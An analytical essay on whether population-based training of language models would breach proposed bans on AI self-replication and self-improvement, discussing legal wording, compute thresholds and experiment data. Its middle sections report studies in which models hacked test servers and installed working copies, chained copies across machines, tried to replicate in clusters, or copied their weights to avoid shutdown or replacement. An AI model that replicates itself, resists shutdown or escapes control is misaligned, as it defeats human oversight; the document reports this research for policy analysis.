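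| Test | Separate runs, same settings | Separate runs, varied settings | Settings change, nothing inherited | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 75.40 (78.00) | 75.82 (77.43) | not tested | 77.59 (78.12) |
| Nemotron | 49.28 (56.81) | 45.89 (60.01) | 52.19 (57.00) | 60.57 (62.03) |
| AppWorld, normal | 76.99 (78.47) | 75.61 (72.77) | 77.77 (81.55) | 84.73 (86.90) |
| AppWorld, harder | 56.83 (68.35) | 52.69 (51.14) | 56.53 (54.00) | 63.18 (64.24) |

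Without inheritance, the average fell by 6.7 to 8.4 points and the best member's score by 5 to 10. On the AppWorld tests, this erased most or all of the average gain over plain separate runs. The missing weights don't account for all of the loss. The members also stopped inheriting hyperparameters, although a ban on copying weights would still allow hyperparameters to be copied, and they all started from identical settings, whereas five members of the full population started from altered ones. The old DeepMind Lab test suggests that sharing hyperparameters alone would not make up the difference, but this may not hold for language models.

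The best-member figures are less favourable to PBT than the averages. The full method's best member beat the best of the eight plain separate runs by 5.2 points on Nemotron and 8.4 on the normal AppWorld test, but trailed it by 4.1 points on the harder AppWorld test. The researchers used only 55 AppWorld tasks to choose the best member, so luck could have played a large part.

PBT's clearest advantage is that it leaves no failed members. On Nemotron, the weakest member by the copying test scored 60.85 percent with the full method and 44.48 percent among the separate runs. This matters most to someone who can do only a few long runs and can't risk losing them. Part of the gain may come from allowing members' evaluation settings to change, because the Nemotron average fell from 60.57 to 58.60 when the researchers kept the randomness of test answers fixed.

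### A population of sixteen

Xu and colleagues also doubled the population for the logic puzzles. The best result is the highest score any member reached in a single test within the first 66 hours, while the counts cover the full runs.

| Measure | 8 members | 16 members |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the puzzles used for copying decisions | 80.35 | 82.10 |
| Best score on the test puzzles | 79.36 | 80.96 |
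| Different sets of hyperparameters tried | 205 | 363 |
| Hyperparameter changes | 204 | 388 |
| Replacements of weights | 82 | 180 |

As the population grew, replacements per member rose slightly, from about ten to about eleven. A measure that counts copying events will therefore more than double when the population doubles, even though the rule and the model are the same.

The 1.6-point improvement on the test puzzles is hard to interpret. The larger population used twice the computing power, about 4,200 processor-hours over the 66 hours. The researchers compared it with the smaller population instead of with 16 separate runs. It also had more chances to get a high score by luck. With 998 puzzles and one attempt at each, chance can easily move a single score by a point.

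### Scale, repetition and use at large companies

All of these language-model results come from one research team, whose member Petrenko also led the work on DexPBT. The models had 4 or 9 billion weights, and training changed only a small set of additional weights, so copying these between machines takes few resources. At a company that trains all the weights of a much larger model, every stored record would take up far more space, and training a population of eight would multiply an already very large cost. The experiments don't show whether copying would still be worthwhile in that setting.

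The experiments also include few repetitions. Xu and colleagues repeated the full method once on Nemotron with different random numbers and got an average of 59.76 percent, close to the original 60.57. The gain was similar with the 9-billion-weight model, where the population averaged 63.8 percent on Nemotron and the separate runs averaged 55.0. The eight members of that population scored within about a point of one another, but they count as far fewer than eight repetitions because they kept receiving each other's weights. The Nemotron gain of roughly ten points is therefore fairly well supported, while the smaller differences on the puzzles could easily change in another run.

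Xu and colleagues write that PBT "has seen little use in LLM post-training", but this describes the research literature and doesn't establish what the companies that build the most capable language models do internally. They name one close relative, PopuLoRA, also from 2026, in which separate populations of teacher and student models develop together. On this evidence, a ban that covered PBT in 2026 would disrupt existing work in robotics, while for language models it would mainly block a promising method that few published projects have adopted.

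## Checking a run against a ban on self-replication

Whether a ban on self-replication covers the eight-member run depends on the ban's wording, which varies between proposals. The best-known wording comes from the March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. Under the heading "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", IDAIS opposed any AI system that is "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes making exact copies as well as "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

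The Global Call's example, given in full on the campaign's website, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers credit this line to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but it would allow such systems with human authorisation alone, whereas the Beijing statement also requires human assistance. On the same website, they summarise the Beijing statement as a call to restrict systems that can "autonomously replicate or evolve without human oversight". They added the word "evolve", which describes PBT better than any word in the statement itself.

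Both clauses cover copying and improvement together, but the part about copying raises problems by itself. Neither clause defines "AI system" or "itself", or specifies whether one approval can cover many copies. A developer can't assume that doubts will be resolved in the run's favour, because the Beijing scientists wanted developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross a red line.

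### Rules already in force

The closest rules in force are about assessing risks. Developers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the European Commission's code of practice. The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that these companies must always assess four risks, including loss of control, and repeat the process until the risk is acceptable. A company could do all this and still carry out a population run. A project that trains a model with 4 billion weights probably wouldn't fall under the chapter.

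The US Senate bill S. 2938, as introduced and reproduced on Congress.wiki, would require a report to Congress on behaviours found in tests of advanced AI systems, including "self-replication capabilities". This provision would not ban self-replication, and the bill is not law.

Anthropic and OpenAI have instead given replication less weight in their safety policies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's policy originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from those thresholds altogether in 2026. OpenAI moved replication from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, so replication test results no longer affect whether a model can be released. The Global Call's website still cites both companies' policies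 as early examples of red lines in practice, which is out of date for replication.

### Whether an AI system does the copying

Both proposed clauses apply only if an AI system does the copying. In the eight-member run, the training processes make the copies, following thresholds that the researchers set beforehand. If "AI system" means the trained network, neither clause applies to the run, because the network doesn't copy anything.

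A regulator has good reasons to want a broader definition of the AI system. A language model can act on a computer only through software that carries out the commands it writes, called a harness. Air and colleagues therefore treat a replica as complete only if it has the weights, the program that runs them and the harness. If the law counted only the weights as the AI system, a developer could argue that the harness, not the model, had done the copying. But if the system includes the harness, it arguably also includes the training process, which does make copies.

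The published description of the run would help anyone making this argument. Xu and colleagues write that "each member makes population decisions on its own", without a central coordinator. This is accurate in their terminology, where a member includes its training process, but someone reading it beside the Beijing clause could take it as an admission that the run violated the clause.

A judge can keep the broader definition without including PBT by asking whether the copying depends on what the model writes. Suppose someone replaced a network in the eight-member run with a device that produced meaningless text, and the marking program still recorded the same scores. The run would make the same copies, because the rule uses only the scores, the running times and random draws. If someone did this to an agent that copies itself by writing commands, the copying would stop, because the model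 directs the copying even though the harness carries it out.

This test works for the puzzle experiment, where each member gives a single written answer and has no tools. It needs more care with AppWorld, where a program runs code that the model writes. A judge would want to know whether that code could reach the shared folder that holds the checkpoints and scores, because a member with access might be able to influence the copying other than by doing well at its tasks.

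### What counts as "itself"

When a weak member receives a strong member's weights, it is hard to find anything that has copied itself. The recipient loses its old weights instead of passing them on, and the donor does not perform the copying.

When a member receives its own earlier state from storage, the result is literally a copy of itself, so this case does fit the wording of the ban. Engineers do the same thing whenever they restore a backup after a crash, so a strictly literal reading applies best to the most harmless copy in the run.

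The word "itself" matters less under the Beijing statement's second sentence, which also covers the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability. Copying a different member would therefore count. A judge who had already decided that the training process was part of the AI system could conclude that each of the 82 replacements created such a system. The altered hyperparameters would not change this, because the sentence does not require an exact copy.

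That reading is too broad. It would restrict nearly all machine learning, because ordinary training programs also produce more capable systems without anyone approving the individual corrections. The statement was evidently not meant to go that far, since it also calls on governments to register training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, which makes sense only if such runs continue. The heading refers to "autonomous" replication, which also suggests a narrower reading, although headings usually carry less weight in legal interpretation than the text below them.

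The word "itself" can also make a ban too narrow. Air and colleagues told language models to take over a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of the attempts that it did not refuse. It had no access to the computers that hold its own weights, so it installed a Qwen model instead of copying itself. The Beijing statement's addition about new systems might not cover this case, because it applies only to systems with "similar or greater abilities" and the Qwen model was probably less capable than Opus 4.6. Read literally, a ban could therefore prohibit restoring an old checkpoint in a closed cluster but allow what Opus 4.6 did, even though Opus 4.6 was the most successful replicator in the study.

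### One approval and 82 copies

The people who started the eight-member run approved the copying rule, the list of machines, the number of members and the permitted range of every hyperparameter. They did not approve individual replacements, and could not have predicted which member would receive which other member's weights. Approving each replacement would have required someone to be on duty day and night for nearly three days.

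Approving a training run can authorise every copy made during it, just as setting up a standing order authorises every later payment. This is probably enough under the Global Call's wording, which requires only authorisation. The Beijing wording is stricter. "Explicit" might mean separate approval for each copy, and "assistance" suggests that a person takes some part in making it. Xu and colleagues provided the machines and wrote the program, which is assistance of a kind. But if that counts, it is hard to think of an automated system that lacks human assistance, so the word adds nothing to the ban.

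Exempting PBT from the ban only because a person approved the run would be risky. In one test, Air and colleagues placed a model on a rented machine and gave it a single prompt. The model took over a second machine and started a copy of itself there, that copy did the same to a third, and a further copy to a fourth. The researchers had approved the experiment, but no human intervened after it started. If one approval at the start always covered everything that followed, a criminal who deliberately released a self-spreading model would be complying with the ban.

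A sensible reading of "approval" covers automatic copies when the person approving them could know where they would go and how many there could be. Before the eight-member run began, its operators could list every machine on which a copy might appear and the largest number of members that could run at once. Even a replacement forced by a crash stayed on those machines. Air and colleagues could do nearly the same, because they had rented all four machines and stopped the chain themselves. Someone who released such a model on the internet could not predict where it would spread or how many copies there could be. On this reading, the 82 replacements are authorised. The literal reading, which requires one signature per copy, would prohibit them even though the operators would learn almost nothing from the extra signatures.

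### A ban on ability and a ban on the act

The Beijing scientists wrote that no system should be "able to" copy itself, and the Global Call's example refers to systems "capable of" replicating. Both wordings cover a system that could copy itself but never has, whereas a ban on the act would be broken only by an actual copy. The Global Call's version would apply as early as development.

For PBT, a ban on the ability to self-replicate shifts attention from the outer loop to the model. A developer breaks the ban if the finished model can install itself on other people's servers, even if it was trained in one ordinary run without any exchange of weights. Another developer may make thousands of copies in a population run without breaking the ban, as long as none of the resulting models can do this.

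Whether a system can replicate also depends on what it is connected to. In the puzzle run, a member cannot start a program on another machine, so the system as operated cannot replicate. Someone could later connect the finished model to tools, and testing would be needed to show whether it could then replicate. Air and colleagues did not test the 4-billion-weight model that Xu and colleagues used. A larger model from the same series, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, failed in all 25 attempts that it did not refuse, so even a ban that took future tools into account would probably not cover the smaller model. This is an inference from size, and a developer who needed certainty would have to test the smaller model.

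A ban on the ability to self-replicate has a serious practical drawback. Anyone can already download models that can replicate under test conditions, including one that runs on a single graphics processor. A strict ban would make it illegal to develop or deploy these models, whatever their operators did. Legislators may want that, but they should know that the wording would have this effect whether or not developers use PBT.

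### Backups, serving and other routine copying

The broad literal reading would also cover backups. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, every learner saves a checkpoint after each round of training. Judging by the usual interval between tests, each member of the eight-member population completed a round about every 12 minutes, which makes roughly 2,600 checkpoints in 66 hours. The separate baseline runs had shorter rounds and, by the same calculation, saved around 3,800. These are only estimates, but ordinary training without a population method seems to have produced more copies than PBT did, even after adding the 82 replacements to PBT's total.

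Each learner also needs a second running copy of its model. One copy is trained, while the other runs in an inference server, a program that uses the model to produce the attempts it learns from. The two copies calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, and Xu and colleagues had to correct for this. In the experiment with simulated e-mail and calendar tasks, the servers also ran the original model, without its additional weights, to judge some of the answers. Anyone counting the AI systems on such a machine would first have to decide whether the model being trained and the model judging its answers are one system or two.

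Engineers often spread large models over many chips. They can divide the weights among the chips, which leaves one copy in several pieces, as Air and colleagues did when they ran their largest Qwen model across two graphics processors. They can also give each chip a full copy and a different share of the training examples, then combine the resulting corrections so that all the copies stay identical. Adding chips to this second kind of run creates more complete copies of the model.

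Serving a model to the public comes closest to the literal meaning of replication. A company that offers a chatbot often uses a program that starts copies of the model on additional machines when requests increase and stops them when requests decrease. Nobody approves the individual copies. If "AI system" includes the software around the model, such a service routinely copies itself. The number of copies also grows with demand, whereas in PBT the number of members stays constant.

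Backups and serving leave the model unchanged, while PBT picks winners, alters their settings and trains them further. That difference may be a reason to examine what the selection rewards, but it doesn't exclude backups and serving from a replication clause read literally. The Beijing statement expressly includes exact copies, so under its wording an unchanged copy is, if anything, the clearer case. A legislator could exempt backups and serving by name. PBT users could fairly ask for the same exemption, since PBT combines a saved file with a program that loads it onto a known machine.

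The purposive reading needs no list of exemptions because it bans only copying that could leave people with running models they cannot locate or stop. It allows backups, serving and PBT only while the operator controls the machines and the program that starts the copies. Air and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the language models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a Kubernetes cluster and came under operational pressure. Companies commonly use Kubernetes, which starts and stops programs across many machines, for demand-driven serving. The same cluster can therefore support routine copying or self-replication, depending on whether a fixed rule or the model controls the copying.

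### What replication tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed the RepliBench tests to measure abilities that autonomous replication would require. According to Air and colleagues, Black and colleagues (2025) divided replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, running them on new machines, and remaining there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks, with a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded.

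A model with a 7 percent chance of success on each attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in the ten attempts, if they are independent. A system that could keep trying unnoticed would also benefit from repeated attempts, but on a real network each failure gives somebody another chance to detect it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how quickly scores have risen. On 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5 percent. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60 percent. The tasks include passing the identity checks of financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet result is based on a different selection of tasks, so it can't be combined with these figures into one trend.

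The Institute ran these tests in controlled environments on simplified tasks, and considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on machines and stay there. Testing the stages separately also makes replication look easier than it is. A model with a 60 percent chance at each of four independent stages will complete all four in only about 13 percent of attempts.

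Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reached more alarming conclusions. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they reported that systems based on two freely available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could already replicate, and could do so to avoid being shut down or to create a chain of replicas. A few months later, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), they extended the tests to 32 systems and found that 11 could replicate. They said they had used the same evaluation protocol as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had both judged the risk from their own models minimal.

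The dispute is largely about what counts as replication. One of the Fudan systems, based on the model Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70 percent of attempts, but Air and colleagues point out that it had direct access to the destination machine, so it did not have to find, pay for or break into one. The Fudan results show that a model can carry out an installation that a competent engineer could also do. This already differs from PBT, because the model gives the commands. But it is still far from creating a population of copies that nobody can find, which would need machines whose owners had not offered them.

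In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) compared the Fudan work with RepliBench. Three of them independently rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered enough of it and would apply outside the laboratory. They rated both studies reasonable on measurement but advised caution on coverage and real-world relevance. They took the Fudan results as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. Their scheme rates such conflicting evidence "Speculative" overall.

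This verdict is less informative for a legislator than it seems. The studies' findings barely conflict, since a model can complete an installation on a machine it has been given and still fail at other stages. Air and colleagues present the RepliBench scores as a sign of considerable ability, while Uuk and colleagues count the same study as evidence against it. The review also omits the newest experiments, because it appeared in October 2026 but assessed only studies found by August 2025.

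### The 2026 experiments

Air and colleagues went beyond the Fudan tests by requiring the model to gain access to the target machine on its own. A run counted as successful if the newly installed model answered requests. Many models refused some runs, and the published success rates exclude those runs. The table also gives the rate with them included. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI installed Qwen weights, while the Qwen models installed their own weights.

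| Model | Working copies | Share of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

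The success rate rose from 6 percent for Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 percent for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Among the Qwen models, the one with 27 billion weights did better than the one with 122 billion, so size alone did not determine success. The column for all runs includes those in which the model refused, while the other column covers only runs in which it complied. The second column matters more for a ban on ability, because a refusal offers little protection if a user can get around it by rewording the request.

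Breaking in was often easier than the steps that followed. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 64 percent of the runs without a refusal but produced a working copy in only 19 percent. This agrees with the UK Institute's finding that models have most trouble with the later stages. The gap may also reflect the weakness of the targets, since each had one easy vulnerability and no further defences.

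In the test with four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, Qwen3.6-27B produced a chain of three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was working and could have continued when the researchers stopped it. In a separate laboratory series, where the researchers restarted the process after each copy, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 percent of runs at the second step and 6 percent at the third. At those rates most chains would end quickly, but a population can still grow if each copy gets many attempts.

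These experiments are the best evidence so far that the danger the bans address is technically possible, but they leave out much of what would make self-replication hard in practice. The researchers provided suitable machines with powerful graphics processors, directed the models to the targets, and had no security staff looking for intruders. But the newest Anthropic or OpenAI model in the study dates from March 2026, so the results may understate what later models can do.

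These results concern ability, but the UK AI Security Institute defines self-replication more narrowly, as a model creating copies of itself without an explicit prompt to do so. Neither the Fudan results nor those of Air and colleagues can show self-replication in that sense if the model was following an instruction to replicate, as it was in the 2026 experiments. Some studies come closer. Besides the cluster experiment, Air and colleagues cite Meinke and colleagues (2024), who found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. The Institute, however, reported no evidence of spontaneous attempts. Both findings could hold if models try to replicate mainly in situations that experimenters have designed to provoke it. The case for a ban therefore rests more on models' ability to replicate than on their tendency to do so.

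### Population-based training beside autonomous replication

The table applies the five questions to the eight-member run and to the kind of autonomous replication that Air and colleagues demonstrated. They controlled all the machines, so the right-hand column also shows where an uncontrolled case would differ.

| Question | Eight-member run | Autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to copy? | A fixed rule that the researchers wrote, using scores, running times and random draws, or responding to a crash | The model, which works out and issues the commands. In the test, a person gave it one instruction at the start |
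| What is copied? | A small set of additional weights, the training program's notes and about half of the hyperparameters | The full weights, the program that runs them, the harness and the original prompt |
| Where does the copy go? | Over an existing member, on one of eight machines known in advance | Onto another machine, in addition to the existing copies. In an uncontrolled case, the machine would belong to someone who had not agreed |
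| What can the copy do there? | Answer puzzles for a marking program, without tools | Run commands, take over a further machine and start another copy |
| Who sets the goal and the range of changes? | The researchers, who fix the score and the permitted range of each hyperparameter | The person who wrote the first prompt, which each copy passes on. In an uncontrolled case, nobody could change it without finding every copy |

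## Checking a run against a ban on self-improvement

Self-improvement is harder to define than self-replication, because every successful training run improves a model, while replication involves an identifiable event, the making of a copy. On the most sensible reading, none of the current proposals would prohibit the eight-member run. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest, with a clause about systems that automate AI research. For populations of much larger models, the bill's limit on computing power matters more than anything in it about self-improvement.

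### Improvement and recursive improvement

The Beijing statement opposes AI systems able to "improve" themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. It sets no minimum, so solving one more puzzle would count. The Global Call's example covers only systems that can improve themselves "significantly", but whether a gain is significant depends on the starting settings and the baseline. From the tuned start, the full method averaged about 2 points more than the separate runs on the test puzzles. From the poor start, it averaged more than 35 points more. The outer loop followed the same rules both times, so a regulator who went by the size of the gain would reach opposite verdicts on the same procedure, depending on how well the researchers had guessed the settings. If the gain is instead measured against the model before any training, nearly every worthwhile run brings a significant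 improvement.

Both clauses also require the system to improve itself. In the eight-member run, the training program corrects the weights and the outer loop changes the settings, while the network only answers puzzles. If "AI system" means the network, neither clause applies. If it includes the programs around the network, the system improves itself. But under that reading, so does each of the eight separate runs, in which no member copies another.

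Improvement is harder to approve than copying. The operators of the eight-member run knew where copies could appear but not how capable the copies would become, and a rising puzzle score doesn't show whether a model has gained other abilities. This uncertainty is small for a model with 4 billion weights that practises logic puzzles. Someone approving a population run with one of the most capable models would need tests during the run to know what the approval covered.

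Bans on recursive self-improvement (RSI) are narrower, because they apply only if the improved system helps to improve the next one. Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop a model, and each new model makes its research 50 percent faster. The next model takes 8 months, the one after it 5.3 months, and the one after that 3.6. If nothing else slowed the work, any number of models would fit into three years:

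12 + 8 + 5.3 + 3.6 + … = 12 / (1 − 2/3) = 36 months

Real research would face other limits, such as a shortage of processors or experiments that take a fixed time, but the proposals target intervals that shrink in this way.

Nothing comparable happens in the eight-member run. A member that solves more puzzles does not become better at training other members, because it takes no part in choosing settings, writing code or picking donors. The run does contain some feedback, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts, and a better model produces more successful attempts to learn from. Khanna's description of RSI, "AI that can train itself", fits this feedback fairly well, but it also fits every other reinforcement-learning run, with or without a population.

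The outer loop also improves the training settings. From the poor start, the median learning rate fell to about a quarter of its initial value, and training went better afterwards. In a limited sense, the run improved its own method of improving. But a good learning rate does not help the loop find an even better one. Throughout the run, the loop changed the settings by the same rule, multiplying or dividing them by random factors within ranges that the researchers fixed.

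### Whether the outer loop is an AI system

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence, which its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described in different ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release of 23 September, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both also include systems capable of disempowering humanity. A small model that solves logic puzzles is far from meeting any of these criteria.

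A second prohibition in the bill is more relevant to PBT. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Using such a system inside a company would count as deploying it. The bill lists six of these characteristics, and the first is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The term "recursive self-improvement" appears in the bill only once and without a definition, according to Del Schlangen, who criticised the bill in the magazine Reason in November 2026.

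The trained network in the eight-member run almost certainly lacks this capacity, although only a test could prove it. The outer loop is a harder case. Choosing a learning rate and deciding which run to continue are part of AI research, and engineers often do both by hand. The outer loop did both for nearly three days without an engineer. If it is an AI system, it arguably has the first characteristic on the list.

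For comparison, a court could use the federal definition of artificial intelligence in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It first describes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have defined. The outer loop makes decisions, and the researchers defined the score. The definition then describes systems that turn what they perceive into models and use those models to work out possible actions. The outer loop doesn't do this, because it only compares scores with thresholds and draws random numbers.

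The EU's AI Act is clearer on this point. One recital, an explanatory paragraph before the articles, excludes from the definition of an AI system those that automatically carry out operations under rules defined solely by people. The outer loop of the eight-member run fits that description exactly. A loop that learned from earlier results which settings to try next would be harder to exclude.

The loop automates part of AI research, but the networks contribute nothing to that automation, just as they contribute nothing to the copying. If the loop and the networks counted as a single system that contains AI and automates part of AI research, the ban would also cover an ordinary search program that starts 40 training runs and keeps the best, since it too combines neural networks with software that does an engineer's work.

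The clause also refers to automating "the process" of research, and the outer loop automates only a small part of it. Xu and colleagues chose the base model and the puzzles, wrote the code, set the thresholds and permitted ranges, tuned the starting settings over several trial runs, and interpreted the results. Whether the loop "greatly" accelerated their work is more debatable. From the poor start, it made up for bad settings that would otherwise have ruined most of the training. From the tuned start, its best member beat the best separate run by about one puzzle. The loop usefully saved the researchers some tuning, but that is far from greatly accelerating research as a whole.

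The eight-member run is therefore probably lawful under this clause, but the penalties for a breach are serious. According to The Standard, individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others a 10-year ban from the AI industry. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets. Recklessness in criminal law usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, and a laboratory knows about the risk once its lawyer has pointed out the broad reading.

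That reading would have strange results. A robotics group could break the law by keeping a PBT script on its computers without ever running it, because the clause covers possession. Using a small population would not avoid the ban either. According to published accounts, the bill's computing threshold applies to its pause on training, while the precursor ban depends on what a system can do.

### The case for a broad ban and the case against it

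Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies already have. The sponsors claim in their own press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is almost the wording of the first precursor. He concedes that "greatly" is debatable. People could disagree about whether the near-doubling in pace that METR found at Anthropic is great enough, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

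Schlangen is probably right that the bill would cover today's most capable models, but the sponsors seem to intend that, since they want to stop things those models can do. In the release, Casar says the bill would "immediately halt" several dangerous capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The sponsors would answer that nobody could undo the harm they have in mind.

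Some people inside the companies share that fear. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". If they are right, accidentally banning some harmless tuning software would matter little by comparison.

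The bill's sponsors could, however, exclude software that adjusts learning rates by a fixed rule without weakening their ban on systems that do research in place of humans. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the bill's purpose as stopping the construction of machines that humans cannot control. A fixed rule for adjusting learning rates contributes little to that danger, and people can read the rule before they run it.

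They may soon have a chance to do so. Casar posted "Ban RSI" in early November, and in an interview released on 11 November he proposed a "skinny bill" that would cover only RSI until people have better control of the situation. He thought it might attract some Republican support. But when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which does not define RSI. If a narrower bill copied the precursor clause unchanged, it would leave the same uncertainty about PBT.

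A definition based on "automate" can cover too much. Other published descriptions would work better for PBT but could leave gaps. Common Dreams explained RSI as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input, which excludes the eight-member run because the model must be the builder. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* connects full RSI with systems "fully building their own successors". That wording excludes PBT even more clearly, but as a legal test it would also exclude a company whose AI did 95 percent of the research, so it would cover almost nothing until it was too late.

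Britain's proposal is harder to judge. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The bill aims to prevent the development of "artificial superintelligence systems" in the UK and beyond. A ban on such systems alone would not affect the eight-member run. A clause on precursors could affect it only if the clause covered automatic tuning, so a developer in Britain would first need to check how the bill defines capabilities that lead to superintelligence. This is a private member's bill, a kind that Parliament very rarely has time to pass.

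### The computing threshold

The Sanders and Casar bill's pause on training generally applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). According to The Standard, the head of the planned federal department would adjust this threshold every year.

The eight-member run used 2,112 processor-hours. Assuming that each processor carried out 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total was

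2,112 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 7.6 × 10²¹ operations

This is about 1/1,300 of the threshold. The assumed processor speed is a round number, but even if each processor had worked ten times as fast as assumed, the run would still be at about 1/130 of the threshold.

The calculation leaves out the training of the base model, which Xu and colleagues downloaded already trained. Initial training of a language model is commonly estimated to take six operations per weight per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reported training its earlier Qwen3 series on about 36 trillion tokens. If the 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model was trained on the same number, its initial training took about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, more than a hundred times as many as the population run. The combined total would still be less than a tenth of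 the threshold.

In such a case, another company used nearly all the computing power that went into the finished model. A rule therefore has to specify whether the base model's training counts. If it doesn't, a developer can take a very capable model, train it a little further and remain far below the threshold. If it does, the developer needs a reliable figure from the company that trained the base model, which may not have published one.

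### Counting per member, per lineage or per population

The computation used to train a population can be counted in several ways. Suppose researchers start with a base model that took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. They create eight members from it and train each with a further 10²⁴ operations. Halfway through, the process training the eventual winner loads an older checkpoint, which discards some of its training. After the base model, the training that led to the winner's final weights took only 0.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

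| Unit | What the count includes | Imagined large run | Above 10²⁵? | Eight-member run, without the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | The base model and everything one member's machines did | 5 × 10²⁴ | No | 9.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Lineage | The base model and only the training that led to the final weights | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | No | About 9.5 × 10²⁰ or less |
| Population | The base model once and the training of all members | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 7.6 × 10²¹ |

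The imagined run is therefore legal under two of the counts and illegal under the third. Counting the base model once for each of the eight members would bring the total to 4 × 10²⁵, although its developer trained it only once.

Counting operations separately for each member leaves a loophole. A developer could train one member with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, copy its weights into a new member, and restart the count at zero. After another 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the weights would have received 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations of training, although neither member had reached the threshold. Ordinary training also keeps complete copies of the model on separate chips, and if each copy counted as a member, almost no run would reach the threshold.

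Counting per lineage closes the loophole, because the training before a copy stays in the total. It is also closest to the wording that The Standard reports, which concerns the computing power used to train a system. But it leaves out the training of members whose weights did not survive, even though their scores helped determine which weights and settings survived. An inspector would also need a complete record of copies to work out the total.

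Counting per population is easier to check, since an inspector can multiply the number of processors by the hours they ran without knowing which member copied which. It may exaggerate how capable the final model is, because training eight members with 10²⁴ operations each does not produce a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴. It also raises a question of fairness, because a developer who trains eight separate models and keeps the best uses just as much computing power. A rule that adds the eight together only when they exchange weights penalises the copying itself, while a rule that always adds them together has to define when separate runs belong to the same project.

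The rule should also specify which computation counts as training. The figure of 7.6 × 10²¹ for the eight-member run includes all the computation used to generate attempts at puzzles and test the members. A developer who counted only the weight updates would report a lower number for the same run, perhaps much lower, because generating long answers takes a language model a lot of computation.

### A pause on all training

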